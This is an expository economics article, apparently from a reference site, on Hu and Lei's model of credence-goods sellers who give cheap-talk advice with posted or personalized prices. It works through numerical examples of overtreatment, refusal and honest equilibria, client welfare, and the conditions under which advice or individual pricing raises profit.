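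When the minor problem has the larger surplus, the seller's best profit is the larger of *l*₂ − *c*₂ and (1 − *q*)*l*₁ − *c*₁. For example, if the costs are the original ones but the loss from an untreated serious problem is only 15, curing it creates a surplus of 3. At a prior of 0.5, the seller's best profit is also 3. The proof's method gives posteriors of 0.3 and 1, with prices of 7 for the minor treatment and 15 for the major one. Everyone who hears "major" has a serious problem, but so do 30% of those who hear "minor", and they pay 7 for a treatment that does nothing for them. The mistakes here are all undertreatment, whereas the unnecessary sales in the original example were all overtreatment.

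### Leaving a treatment off the list

With two treatments, the instruction to set some prices too high for clients to accept matters only when the seller stays silent, but with three it can also matter when he gives useful advice. This example keeps the original numbers and adds a moderate problem, which costs the client 20 if untreated, and a middle treatment, which cures minor and moderate problems and costs the seller 8. Out of 100 clients, 30 have a minor problem, 40 a moderate one and 30 a serious one.

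Without advice, the seller would sell everyone the major treatment for 20, which is the average loss, and earn 8 per sale. He could instead post prices of 10, 14 and 18 for the three treatments and advise honestly. Every client would then get the right treatment, but he would earn only 6 per sale, so he would rather give no advice.

His best option is to stop offering the minor treatment. He recommends the middle treatment to the 40 clients with a moderate problem and 10 of those with a minor one, and charges each their expected loss of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18. He recommends the major treatment to the 30 clients with a serious problem and the remaining 20 with a minor one, and charges each their expected loss of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22. His margin is 10 in both groups.

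Neither group wants the other's treatment. The first group values the major treatment at 18, below its posted price of 22, because none of its members has a serious problem. The second group values the middle treatment at only 4, because it would help only the clients with minor problems.

All 30 clients with a minor problem get more treatment than they need, although the seller could cure each of them at a cost of 4. He never recommends the minor treatment because it could earn him at most 6, and if he recommended it to anyone, his other recommendations could earn him at most 6 too. He would have the same reason to leave it out if he quoted prices individually, so its absence doesn't show that a single price list is too rigid.

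### Quoting the price after the advice

So far, "personalized quotes" has meant prices that fit the client's belief. Hu and Lei describe an alternative game, with a different order of moves, to show that a seller could actually set such prices.

1. The seller learns the client's problem.
2. He sends her a message.
3. He quotes her a price for each treatment.
4. She buys one of the treatments or nothing.
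5. Both receive their payoffs.

Unlike with a posted list, the seller now knows the client's problem when he chooses his prices, so she may learn something about it from them. Suppose a mechanic tells every owner "it needs some work", then offers the minor repair for 10 if the problem is minor and the major repair for 18 if it is serious. The owner can't infer her problem from the message, but she can infer it from the quote. A client's belief can therefore depend on both the message and the prices, which would make this game much harder to analyse.

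Hu and Lei get round this by relabelling the messages. The mechanic could use two different sentences, such as "it needs some minor work" and "it needs some major work", and follow each with the same quote as before. The owner now learns from the sentence what she used to learn from the price. The same method works for more complicated patterns. Each combination of an old message and an old set of prices gets its own message, and the client's final beliefs, the prices and the purchases stay the same. The method requires only that the seller has enough different messages, which is a weak requirement if he can speak in sentences.

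It is therefore enough to consider equilibria in which the client has settled on a belief about her problem by the time she hears the price. The most the seller can then earn from her is the value of the profit function at that belief. He knows what each belief is worth to him, so he only has to choose what to tell her. Lipnowski and Ravid solved this cheap-talk problem, and the solution is the quasiconcave envelope of the profit function.

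A client might still hear a quote she did not expect. Hu and Lei treat this much as they treat unexpected messages. If she then becomes certain that she has the problem with the smallest surplus, the seller can earn at most 6 from her in the two-problem example. He already earns at least that at every prior, so he has no reason to give her an unexpected quote.

A mechanic who posts his prices therefore gives up no profit by doing so, provided that his customers are alike when they walk in and that he chose the prices well. To choose them well, he needs to know how much the customer would lose from each problem and, if the prior may be above the threshold, what she believes before he speaks. A mechanic who quotes individually needs the same information, but he can correct a bad price with the next customer. The model leaves this possibility out because it has only one round. The theorem also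 compares the best equilibrium under each arrangement, so it does not guarantee that a seller who switches from one to the other will earn the same profit.

### Sellers of other products

The March 2025 revision of the paper extends the result beyond credence goods, which become one application of a more general theorem. Hu and Lei consider a seller of several products who knows more than consumers do about what each product is worth to them. He posts a price list and divides the market into segments by giving different consumers different advice. Charging different segments different prices, as a cinema does with student tickets, is called third-degree price discrimination. A cinema can ask for a student card, whereas Hu and Lei's seller creates his segments through his advice. He gains nothing from personalized prices as long as he is willing to put any given consumer into any segment and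 consumers are free to buy what they like.

The proof carries over, at least when each consumer buys no more than one product, because it uses only the fact that the most a consumer will pay for a product is the average of its possible values to her, weighted by her beliefs. It does not require the major treatment to cure everything that the minor one does.

A shop sells two models of running shoe. The right model is worth 100 to a runner and the wrong one 40, and half of runners need each model. The first model costs the shop 30 and the second 50. The assistant can see from a runner's stride which model she needs, but the runner can't tell. Without advice, she would pay up to 70 for either, so the shop would sell everyone the first model at a margin of 40.

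With advice, the shop can earn 50 per runner. Of 80 runners, the assistant recommends the second model, priced at 100, to 20 who need it. He recommends the first model, priced at 80, to the other 60, of whom 40 need it and 20 do not. A runner in the larger group has a two-thirds chance of getting the right shoe, so the first model is worth exactly 80 to her. She values the second model at only 60, and a runner in the smaller group values the first model at 40, so nobody wants to switch. Both recommendations earn the shop a margin of 50. The assistant would charge the same two prices if he could quote each runner a separate price privately.

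This result depends on the seller's temptation to mislead. Hu and Lei find that it no longer holds once they relax the requirement that he be willing to give each consumer the advice he gives her. A seller who can commit to a rule for his advice may therefore benefit from personalized prices.

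## Why may the client gain nothing from the advice?

At a prior of 0.2, the seller earns at most 6 per client, whether he posts a price list or quotes individually. If every client got the right treatment, there would be 8.4 per client to share. That leaves up to 2.4 for the client, though she may get none of it.

Hu and Lei measure the client's welfare by the value of the seller's services, which is her expected payoff when she consults him minus her expected payoff from buying nothing. At a prior of 0.2, a client who buys nothing expects to lose 14. If she consults the seller and pays 12 on average for a certain cure, his services are worth 2 to her. An individual client can end up worse off after consulting him, but the average value can't be negative because she is free to hear the advice and leave.

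### Why a client-worst equilibrium always exists

In a client-worst equilibrium, the client gains nothing from the seller's services. Hu and Lei prove that such an equilibrium exists at every prior, for any number of problems and treatments. Their proof reuses the price list that earns the seller as much as personalized quotes. On that list, the price of each treatment is exactly what it is worth to the client whom the seller advises to buy it, so she would be just as well off leaving without treatment.

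The client also expects to gain nothing before she hears the advice. In the example, she has an even chance of paying 10 or 18, which averages 14, and she would also lose 14 on average without treatment. These averages are equal for any splitting because her posteriors average to her prior. The advice is informative, since a client who hears "minor" can be certain of what is wrong. But the seller set his prices with that advice in mind, so she gains nothing by acting on it.

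If advice can't raise the seller's profit, there is an equilibrium that is worst for the client and in which the advice conveys no information. The seller sets the monopoly prices given the client's prior beliefs and tells every client the same thing.

The theorem gives the client's worst possible outcome, which may not be the one that occurs. At a prior of 0.2, she can also do better while the seller earns the same.

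### Three equilibria with the same profit

Of 30 clients, suppose 24 have a minor problem and 6 have a serious one. Without treatment, they would lose 24 × 10 + 6 × 30 = 420 in total. The right treatments would cost the seller 168, so the surplus is 252, of which he can earn 180.

In the overtreatment equilibrium, he posts prices of 10 and 18 and, as before, also sells the major treatment to 9 of the 24 clients with a minor problem (37.5%). The clients pay 420 in total, exactly what they would have lost without treatment. The 6 with a serious problem each pay 18 to avoid a loss of 30, so together they gain 72. But the 9 overtreated clients each pay 18 to avoid a loss of 10, so together they lose 72. They never find out, because the major treatment cured them.

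The seller doesn't keep that 72, because each unnecessary major treatment brings in 8 more than the minor one would have but also costs him 8 more to provide.

In the refusal equilibrium, the expert posts prices of 10 and 30 and tells everyone the truth. Clients who hear "major" accept only one time in three, which removes his reason to lie. On average, 2 of the 6 clients with a serious problem buy the treatment and 4 go without. Each refusal loses a surplus of 18, or 72 in total.

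In the honest equilibrium, the prices are again 10 and 18, the seller tells the truth, and every client buys what he recommends. The 6 clients with a serious problem gain 72 in total, and the others gain nothing.

| Totals for 30 clients | Overtreatment | Refusal | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted prices | 10 and 18 | 10 and 30 | 10 and 18 |
| Clients who hear "major" | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Clients who buy the major treatment | 15 | 2 | 6 |
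| Payments to the seller | 420 | 300 | 348 |
| Losses from untreated problems | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Seller's costs | 240 | 120 | 168 |
| Seller's profit | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Clients' gain | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Wasted surplus | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| Clients' gain, per client | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |

The overtreatment and honest equilibria have the same price list and profit. They differ only in what the seller does with 9 clients on whom he earns 6 either way. Someone who saw only his prices and profit could not tell which equilibrium his clients were in, although the average client's payoff differs by 2.4 between the two.

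The earlier equilibrium with prices of 10 and 22 is also client-worst, and it wastes surplus in both ways. Some clients pay for more treatment than they need, while others refuse a treatment that would have been worth its cost. The average waste must again be 72, because the seller earns 180 of the 252 and the clients gain nothing.

### The range of possible gains

Hu and Lei find every equilibrium for two problems when curing the serious one creates the larger surplus, as it does here. At any prior between 0 and 0.4, the minor treatment costs 10 in all of these equilibria, and a client who hears "minor" does have a minor problem. This is because at least one message must leave the client with a belief below 0.4 and earn the seller 6, and in that range the profit function reaches 6 only at a belief of 0. So none of these equilibria involves undertreatment, and a client with a serious problem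 goes uncured only if she refuses the major treatment.

The equilibria differ in how often the seller tells clients with a minor problem that it is major. With prices of 10 and 18, he can mislead any share of these clients up to 37.5%, and each unnecessary treatment costs the clients 8.

| Clients overtreated, out of 24 with a minor problem | Belief after "major" | Average gain per client |
|---|---|---|
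| 9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.87 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.40 |

The share can take any value in between, so the gain can too.

Every belief above 0.4 in the table also has a client-worst equilibrium with the same advice. The seller charges the full value of the major treatment at that belief, and clients refuse it often enough to lower his average earnings from it to 6. For example, at a belief of 0.75, he charges 25 and clients accept 6 times in 13.

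Hu and Lei show that, at any prior between 0 and the threshold of 0.4, the client's gain can be anything from zero to the whole surplus left after the seller's profit. In the example, the upper limit is 12*q*, because honest advice at prices of 10 and 18 is worth 12 to each client with a serious problem and nothing to the others. The limit is 1.2 at a prior of 0.1 and approaches 4.8 as the prior approaches 0.4. For three or more problems, Hu and Lei prove that a client-worst equilibrium exists but do not work out the full range of gains.

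### When serious problems are common

Above the threshold, the client's possible gain drops to zero. Suppose the prior is 0.6, so that 18 of the 30 clients have a serious problem. The only equilibrium is silent. The seller offers only the major treatment, at 22, and everyone buys it. He earns 10 per client, although the right treatments would have created a surplus of 13.2 per client. The difference of 3.2 is the cost of overtreating the 12 clients with a minor problem, at 8 each, averaged over all 30 clients.

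Informative advice would earn the seller less, because at least one message would leave the client with a belief below 0.6, where the seller can't earn 10.

The outcome depends on which equilibrium the two sides play when the prior is 0.2, but hardly at all when it is 0.6. If the prior is 0.6 and the seller offers only the major treatment at 21.99, then whatever pattern of advice he follows, some message must leave the client with a belief of 0.6 or more, and she then strictly prefers to buy. He will send a different message only if she is just as likely to buy after it, so he is sure of a margin of 9.99 on every client, and each client gains a cent.

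Honest advice at prices of 10 and 18 would be better for the clients and the seller together. The clients would gain 7.2 each on average, while the seller's profit would fall from 10 to 6. The clients could afford to compensate him, but they have no way to do so in this game. He earns money only by selling treatments, and a client who has just heard that her problem is minor won't pay more than 10.

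### Does the seller extract the surplus?

In these examples, the seller doesn't extract all the surplus in a client-worst equilibrium. At a prior of 0.2 he earns 6 of a possible 8.4, or about 71%, and at 0.6 he earns 10 of 13.2, or about 76%. When all clients buy, he collects everything they are willing to pay, but he spends some of it on treatments they don't need. In the refusal equilibrium he collects less, because most of the clients with a serious problem don't buy.

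Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe a monopolist who takes the whole surplus from clients who commit in advance to following his recommendation. He earns the most by charging the same margin on both treatments and providing the right one, so there is no waste. With the numbers used here, the margin would be 8.4 and the prices 12.40 and 20.40. The client would pay 14 on average and gain nothing. A client who was free to choose would not accept these prices, because after hearing "minor" she would refuse to pay 12.40 to avoid a loss of 10.

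*Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) contains both versions of a zero gain in a single model. The expert must cure any problem he agrees to treat, but the consumer can't see which treatment he used. She can pay to investigate his recommendation before she accepts it. If investigating is prohibitively expensive, she gains nothing and wastefully rejects some recommendations, much as in the refusal equilibrium. If it is free, the market is efficient, but the expert takes all the gains.

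### Which equilibrium should one expect?

Below the threshold, a lot depends on how the seller behaves when he has no financial reason to prefer one recommendation to another. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that he is honest in this case. They acknowledge that without this assumption there would be other equilibria, in which customers believe that a seller who charges equal margins deliberately mistreats them. They call these equilibria implausible because a little guilt about providing the wrong treatment would have much the same effect as their assumption. The overtreatment equilibrium seems open to the same objection, since the seller gives 9 clients the wrong treatment and earns nothing extra.

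A seller has a reason to want his clients' trust if they commit themselves in advance, but may have none if they choose freely. Suppose clients expect him to overtreat 37.5% of minor problems. If they must commit, they will agree to a margin of at most 6, instead of 8.4, so his bad reputation reduces what he earns. If they choose freely, he earns 6 whether they expect this much overtreatment or none, and they bear the cost.

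Guilt also does not ensure honesty, because the seller sets the prices. If providing an unnecessary treatment feels to him like losing 0.05, he strictly prefers to be honest at prices of 10 and 18. At 10 and 18.05, the extra margin exactly offsets the guilt, and he is indifferent again. He would slightly prefer these prices, because clients with a serious problem pay him 0.05 more. The honest and overtreatment equilibria are then both possible, as before.

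A better argument for honesty is that the overtreatment equilibrium leaves the seller no room for error. If clients suspect him of overtreating 10 of the 24 instead of 9, the major treatment is worth only 17.50 to those who hear "major", and they all refuse to pay 18. When clients expect honest advice, it is worth 30 to them, so modest suspicion does him no harm. The model omits this risk because its clients know exactly how he gives advice. A real mechanic, who can only guess how much his customers trust him, would be wise to keep overtreatment well below the limit, though he need not be perfectly honest.

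The effort of visiting the seller works in the same direction. Hu and Lei's client consults him for free, whereas Dulleck and Kerschbamer's spends time and effort on each visit. If she valued that time and effort at 0.5, she would stay at home unless she expected to gain at least that much. At prices of 10 and 18, the seller could then overtreat at most 7 of the 24 clients with a minor problem without losing customers. If he overtreated 7, the client's gain would be about 0.53, barely more than the 0.5 she gives up by visiting.

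The refusal equilibrium may seem odder, because clients must turn down exactly two out of three recommendations that they believe. Cutting the price slightly to win them all over would not work for the seller, because he would then say "major" to everyone. The clients' refusals keep his advice honest, even though no individual client refuses for that reason. Clients would do no better if they didn't believe him at all. He would then sell everyone the minor treatment for 8 and earn 4 per client, while the clients would still gain nothing and the 6 with a serious problem would go uncured.

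The seller also has no financial reason to choose the one price list that makes fully honest advice credible. With the minor treatment at 10, he can earn 6 per client at any price from 18 to 30 for the major one. If he charges 18.10 instead of 18, fully honest advice is no longer credible, and every equilibrium that earns him 6 leaves the client with no gain. Hu and Lei show that the client's best possible payoff drops suddenly like this whenever a price list moves even slightly away from equal margins.

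Fong, Liu and Wright (2014), in *On the role of verifiability and commitment in credence goods markets*, question the assumption of honesty in a similar model, where the client can only accept or refuse the treatment the expert recommends. Economists had generally thought that such markets were efficient if the client could verify her treatment. Fong and colleagues find that, whatever the costs and probabilities, these markets also have equilibria in which the expert makes fraudulent recommendations and clients get inefficient treatment. They also find that having some honest experts in the market may lead the others to cheat more.

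The running example suggests one way clients could gain nothing. Suppose half of all sellers are always honest, everyone posts prices of 10 and 18, and clients can't tell the sellers apart. The dishonest half can then overtreat 75% of their clients with a minor problem, twice the earlier share, and a client who hears "major" will still believe there is a 0.4 chance that the problem is major. Clients as a group gain nothing, just as if all sellers overtreated 37.5% of clients with a minor problem. They are sure to gain something only if more than five in eight sellers are honest. If four in five are honest and the rest recommend the major treatment to everyone, the average gain is 1.12, a little under half of what fully honest advice would give them.

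Hu and Lei do not predict which equilibrium a market will reach. They write that even if a regulator imposed equal margins, the client's actual gain would depend on the institutional context. That context, which their model doesn't describe, could include the share of honest sellers, the cost of a visit and what clients have heard about the seller.

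## When does giving advice raise the seller's profit?

A seller who gives no advice sells every client the same treatment and earns the value of the profit function at the client's prior belief. Giving advice is worthwhile for him only if he can earn more than that by doing so.

### Two problems

In the running example, the seller can earn 6 per client with advice at any prior *q* up to 0.4. Without advice, the seller earns the larger of 6 − 10*q* and 20*q* − 2. The gain from advice is 10*q* until *q* reaches 4/15, and 8 − 20*q* from there to 0.4. It peaks at about 2.67 when *q* is 4/15, where profit without advice is lowest.

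If the prior probability that a client's problem is serious is zero, the seller has nothing to advise her about. Between zero and 0.4, he earns less from a client who has received no advice than from one who knows her problem is minor, so he gains by reassuring some clients and alarming the rest. Above 0.4, he earns more from a client who has received no advice, so reassuring any client would reduce his profit from her.

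If the minor problem has the larger surplus, advice raises profit at higher values of *q*. In the earlier variant, with surpluses of 6 for the minor problem and 3 for the serious one, selling everyone the minor treatment without advice earns more than 3 as long as *q* is below 0.3, and advice raises profit when *q* is between 0.3 and 1. In both versions, advice raises profit when selling without it earns less than the smaller of the two surpluses.

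### The second-highest surplus

With more than two problems, we can number them from the easiest to cure to the hardest. Treatment 2 then cures problems 1 and 2, treatment 3 cures problems 1 to 3, and so on. The surplus of a problem is the loss it causes if untreated minus the cost of the treatment with the same number.

Hu and Lei (2023) state a condition that covers any number of problems. Advice raises the seller's profit if and only if his profit without advice is below the second-highest surplus. The client must think that every problem is possible. If she has ruled one out, the condition applies to the remaining problems.

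The second-highest surplus matters because it limits what the seller can earn with advice. Suppose he earns more with advice than by staying silent. He must then use his messages to sell at least two different treatments, because if he sold only one, he could earn just as much by selling it to everyone without advice. At least one of these treatments therefore doesn't have the highest surplus. If harder problems always cause larger losses, no client will pay more for that treatment than the loss from the hardest problem it cures, so the seller earns at most the second-highest surplus from it. He must earn the same from every message, so he can't earn more than that with advice. If he already earns that much by staying silent, advice can't raise his profit.

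The other half of the argument covers a seller whose profit without advice is below the second-highest surplus. At least two treatments would then each earn him more than he makes now if he sold them to clients who were certain they needed them. Without advice he sells only one treatment, so at least one of these more profitable treatments goes unsold. He can use advice to sell it at a higher margin to a small group of clients, most or all of whom need it.

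The remaining clients must also become more profitable, which requires the departing group to value the old treatment less than the average client does. That is easy if the neglected treatment is the stronger one, since the old treatment would do nothing for clients who need something stronger. If the neglected treatment is the weaker one, the seller has to choose the group more carefully and may need to mix clients with different problems. When losses rise with difficulty, he can always find a suitable group. (If silence earns less than even the smallest surplus, he can skip all this and give honest advice at equal margins.)

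When the two highest surpluses are equal, Hu and Lei's condition implies that advice raises the seller's profit at every prior that leaves all problems possible. A silent seller can earn the highest surplus only if the client is certain which problem she has. For example, if an untreated serious problem costs 18 in the running example, both surpluses are 6. The seller can then charge 10 and 18, advise honestly, and earn 6 from every client, which is the entire surplus. If he stays silent, he earns slightly less, 5.92, even at a prior of 0.99. Equal surpluses also remove the usual waste, because he can take the entire surplus without giving any client the wrong treatment.

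### Three problems, two treatments for sale

This example adds a harder problem to the original two. The untreated losses are 10, 30 and 40, and the treatments cost 4, 12 and 20, so the surpluses are 6, 18 and 20. Out of 100 clients, 50 have problem 1, 30 have problem 2 and 20 have problem 3.

If the seller gave no advice, he could charge 5 for treatment 1, 14 for treatment 2 or 22 for treatment 3. His margins would be 1, 2 and 2, so he would earn at most 2 per client. This is far below the second-highest surplus of 18, so advice should raise his profit.

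Suppose the seller starts by selling treatment 2 to everyone, then tells the 20 clients with problem 3 the truth. They would pay up to 40 for treatment 3, which gives him a margin of 20. Treatment 2 can help all of the other 80 clients, so it is now worth 17.50 to them instead of 14, and his margin on it rises to 5.50. He would earn more from both groups than before, but his advice isn't credible, because he would rather recommend treatment 3 to everyone.

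He can fix this by also recommending treatment 3 to some of the clients with problem 1. They value any treatment that cures them at only 10, so moving them lowers what the group buying treatment 3 will pay and raises what the group buying treatment 2 will pay. He stops when the two margins are equal.

The common margin, *v*, follows from the sizes of the groups. To earn *v* on treatment 2 he must charge 12 + *v*. Its buyers lose 10 or 30 without treatment, so a fraction (*v* + 2) ÷ 20 of them must have problem 2. Since 30% of all clients have that problem, the group is 0.3 × 20 ÷ (*v* + 2), or 6 ÷ (*v* + 2), of the total. The same steps for treatment 3 give a group of 6 ÷ (*v* + 10). Together the groups contain everyone, so

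6 ÷ (*v* + 2) + 6 ÷ (*v* + 10) = 1.

Multiplying out gives *v*² = 52, so *v* is about 7.21. The prices are about 19.21 for treatment 2 and 27.21 for treatment 3. No other advice or price list earns the seller more.

The seller no longer offers treatment 1, although half of the clients need nothing else. As in the earlier example with a middle treatment, he leaves it out because it can't earn him more than 6.

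| Per client, unless stated | Silence | Honest advice | Most profitable advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices posted | Treatment 2 only, at 14 | 10, 18 and 26 | Treatments 2 and 3 only, at 19.21 and 27.21 |
| Buyers of treatments 1, 2 and 3, out of 100 | 0, 100, 0 | 50, 30, 20 | 0, about 65, about 35 |
| Seller's profit | 2 | 6 | 7.21 |
| Clients' average gain | 0 | 6.40 | 0 |
| Wasted surplus | 10.40 | 0 | 5.19 |

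Switching from honest advice to the most profitable advice earns the seller another 1.21 and leaves the average client 6.40 worse off. With two problems and a prior of 0.2, the seller lost no profit by being honest. In the current example, the client gains nothing in any equilibrium. The seller needs every client to pay the full value of her treatment, and if he stops overtreating some clients in one group, he has to move them to the other group and charge less there.

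His profit of 7.21 is also well below the ceiling of 18. The condition predicts whether advice raises his profit, but not by how much. His profit falls short because many clients have problem 1, and they lower the price in whichever group he puts them. If only 10% of clients had that problem, 50% had problem 2 and 40% had problem 3, the same method would earn him about 16.36, compared with 12 without advice.

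### When the harder problem is the milder one

So far we have assumed that a problem that is harder to cure is also worse to live with. Hu and Lei (2023) state that they do not require this. A resistant infection, for example, may need a stronger antibiotic than an ordinary one but make the patient less ill.

With only two problems, the condition still holds after such a reversal. If the minor problem causes the larger loss, the seller always earns at least the smaller surplus without giving advice, by selling everyone the major treatment, and advice never helps him. With three problems, the condition can fail in both directions. The following two counterexamples are not from Hu and Lei, but they can be checked with arithmetic alone.

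In the first one, advice pays although the condition rules it out. There are 60 clients.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if untreated | 30 | 20 | 22 |
| Cost of the treatment with that number | 4 | 10 | 21 |
| Surplus | 26 | 10 | 1 |
| Clients with the problem | 34 | 15 | 11 |
| Margin if everyone buys that treatment in silence | 13 | 12 | 5.03 |

A seller who gives no advice earns 13 by selling treatment 1 to everyone for 17. He can earn more by giving advice, even though the second-highest surplus is only 10 and comparing the two figures would predict no gain. Suppose he withdraws treatment 3 and charges 19 for treatment 1 and 25 for treatment 2. He recommends treatment 2 to all 15 clients with problem 2 and to 15 of those with problem 1. Their average loss is 25, so they are just willing to pay for it. He recommends treatment 1 to the other 19 clients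 with problem 1 and to the 11 with problem 3. It cures only the 19 with problem 1 and saves each of them 30, so its average value to the 30 clients is 19, exactly its price.

The seller earns a margin of 15 on both treatments. No buyer wants to switch, because the buyers of treatment 2 value treatment 1 at 15 and the buyers of treatment 1 value treatment 2 at 19. Advice raises the seller's profit from 13 to 15.

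Hu and Lei's proof assumes at this point that a treatment's margin can't exceed the surplus of its own problem, which would limit treatment 2's margin to 10. Here the margin is 15, because half of the treatment's buyers have problem 1, which is easier to cure but causes a larger loss.

The opposite failure needs only 10 clients.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if untreated | 30 | 30 | 20 |
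| Cost of the treatment with that number | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Surplus | 29 | 28 | 10 |
| Clients with the problem | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Margin if everyone buys that treatment in silence | 5 | 10 | 14 |

Silence earns 14, half of the second-highest surplus of 28, so advice should pay handsomely. In fact it adds nothing.

No pattern of advice can earn the seller more than 14 from every group. To earn more than 14 on treatment 3, he would have to charge more than 24. Clients with problem 3 lose only 20 without treatment and the others lose 30, so a group will pay more than 24 only if it contains more than two others for every three clients with problem 3. Treatments 1 and 2 do nothing for problem 3, and to earn more than 14 on either of them he would need a group in which more than half of the clients had one of the other problems. Every group would therefore need more than two others for every three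 clients with problem 3, but there are only four others for the six clients with problem 3, which is exactly two for every three.

The seller would like to pick out the clients with problems 1 and 2 and sell them their cheap treatments. But these clients value treatment 3 more than the others do, and without them the others would pay less for it. Hu and Lei's proof does not account for this because it relies on their analysis of the two-problem case, in which the harder problem has the larger surplus.

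Their corollary also fails. If the loss from problem 2 were 31, the two highest surpluses would both be 29. The seller would earn 14.20 by staying silent, and giving advice would still not increase that profit.

Meeting the condition guarantees that advice raises profit if every harder problem causes a strictly larger loss than the easier ones. Equal losses aren't enough. Suppose three problems each cost the client 10 if untreated, the treatments cost 4, 5 and 6, and 90% of clients have problem 3. Without giving advice, the seller earns 4, which is less than the second-highest surplus of 5. But treatment 3 never sells for more than 10, and too few clients have the other problems for him to earn more without selling it, so advice cannot raise his profit above 4.

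The counterexamples do not affect the central theorem on personalized pricing, because its proof does not depend on the order of the losses. They apply to the condition as Hu and Lei stated it in April 2023. In the abstract of their March 2025 revision, Hu and Lei still say they discuss when a credence goods seller benefits from communication, but the abstract does not include the condition or any restriction on losses.

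## Under what conditions does individual pricing pay?

A seller who can commit to a rule for his advice doesn't need to earn the same margin on every recommendation. Hu and Lei's irrelevance result then no longer holds, because clients who face a posted price list may buy treatments he meant for other clients.

### A seller who is bound to tell the truth

An example with two problems shows this. Half of all clients have a minor problem, and each loses 30 if it goes untreated. The other half have a serious problem, and each loses 20 if it goes untreated. Treatment costs the seller 4 for a minor problem and 10 for a serious one, so "serious" here means more expensive to treat. The right treatment creates a surplus of 26 for a minor problem and 10 for a serious one, or 18 on average.

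Suppose the seller would lose his licence for a false diagnosis, so he always tells the truth and everyone knows it. If he quotes individually, he charges clients with a minor problem 30 for the minor treatment and quotes them a higher price for the major one. He charges clients with a serious problem 20 for the major treatment. Everyone accepts, and he earns the entire surplus of 18 per client.

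Now the seller posts the same two prices on the wall. A client with a minor problem sees that the major treatment would also cure her and costs 10 less, so she buys it instead. Everyone pays 20 for the major treatment, and his profit falls to 10.

The seller could charge 20 for both treatments, so that nobody gains by switching, or he could withdraw the major treatment and charge 30 for the minor one. He earns 13 either way. He would earn 15 if he gave no diagnosis and sold everyone the major treatment for 25, the average loss.

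No posted list can earn 18. The seller would have to give every client the right treatment and charge her its full value to her. Only the list of 30 and 20 has those prices, and we have just seen that it doesn't work. If he can choose which advice rule to bind himself to, the best one reveals very little. Out of 100 clients, he might tell 10 of the 50 with a minor problem what is wrong and give the other 90 the same vague message. Those 90 would lose 24.44 on average without treatment, so he charges 24.44 for either treatment. The 10 clients he has told take the minor treatment, which costs him 6 less than the major one. This earns him 15.04 per client, and no rule combined with a posted list can earn more than 26 − 2√30, or about 15.05.

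| Advice and prices | Who buys what | Seller's profit | Clients' average gain | Wasted surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, individual quotes of 30 and 20 | Everyone buys the right treatment | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Truth, posted prices of 30 and 20 | Everyone buys the major treatment | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Truth, both treatments posted at 20 | Everyone buys the right treatment | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Truth, minor treatment only, at 30 | Clients with a serious problem go untreated | 13 | 0 | 5 |
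| Silence, major treatment only, at 25 | Everyone buys the major treatment | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| Truth for 10 clients in 100, both treatments at 24.44 | Those 10 buy the minor treatment, the rest the major one | 15.04 | 0.56 | 2.40 |

Individual pricing therefore raises this seller's profit by about a fifth. Every client also gets the right treatment, though the clients gain nothing from that.

Without the threat to his licence, individual pricing would lose its advantage. The seller would earn 26 by saying "minor" and only 10 by saying "major", so clients would not believe him. His profit falls steadily from 26 to 10 as the client becomes more certain of a serious problem, so cheap talk cannot raise it, and he could earn at most 15 with either kind of pricing. Being able to commit is worth 3 per client to a seller who quotes individually and about 0.05 to one who posts a list. Real sellers can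 presumably commit only partly, since their customers catch some false diagnoses and miss others.

### Why unequal margins let clients switch

The irrelevance proof used equal margins to show that no client would want a treatment meant for another group. That reasoning fails when the margins are 26 and 10. A client with a minor problem values the major treatment at 30, so she wants to buy it at its price of 20. The seller doesn't want to sell it to her, because even at a price of 30 he would earn only 30 − 10 = 20, less than the 26 he earns on the minor treatment.

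This happens only with a particular pattern of losses. In the running example, the losses are 10 and 30, and a truthful seller can set his posted prices equal to them. A client with a minor problem won't pay 30 to avoid a loss of 10, and the minor treatment is useless to a client with a serious problem. At a prior of 0.2, the seller earns the entire surplus of 8.4 per client, so individual quotes could not earn him more.

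The same reasoning extends to any number of problems. A seller who can commit to the truth and quote individually always takes the entire surplus. With a posted list, he can take it all only by charging, for each treatment, the full loss from the hardest problem it cures. Clients accept that list unless some harder problem causes a smaller loss than an easier one. In that case the stronger treatment is cheaper, so clients with the easier problem buy it instead. In this model, then, individual pricing pays for a seller with full commitment exactly when the losses are out of order in this way. This rule follows directly from Hu and Lei's assumptions about costs and treatments, though it is not theirs.

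A client with a minor problem saves 10 by switching, a gain economists call an information rent. The seller has to leave her this rent if he wants her to know what is wrong and still buy the treatment meant for her. In *Screening with Persuasion*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025) study how a seller can reduce such rents by telling buyers less. Their seller offers products of different quality on a public menu and can't personalize his prices. He decides how much each buyer learns about what quality is worth to her, and can commit to that decision. Bergemann and colleagues justify ruling out personalized prices by arguing that search engines and comparison sites make it hard to charge people different prices for the same thing.

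They prove that the best menu always has a finite number of products, even if buyers' values vary continuously. Two buyers with almost the same value should get almost the same quality, so selling them an identical product wastes very little. If their values are close enough, the seller saves more than that in rent by keeping them from learning which of them has the higher value. Pooling buyers in this way can also pay when there are only finitely many values. If those values are evenly spaced, pooling always pays when their entropy exceeds that of nine equally likely values. A seller who could quote each buyer a private price would have no rent to save and could tell her exactly what the product was worth to her. The same trade-off explains why the committed seller above tells buyers almost nothing.

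### Clients who differ before the seller speaks

In Hu and Lei's model, clients are identical until the seller advises them. In practice, a mechanic can often see that one customer drives a taxi and will lose a day's income without it, while another has a second car at home. Such differences make individual pricing profitable even when advice is cheap talk.

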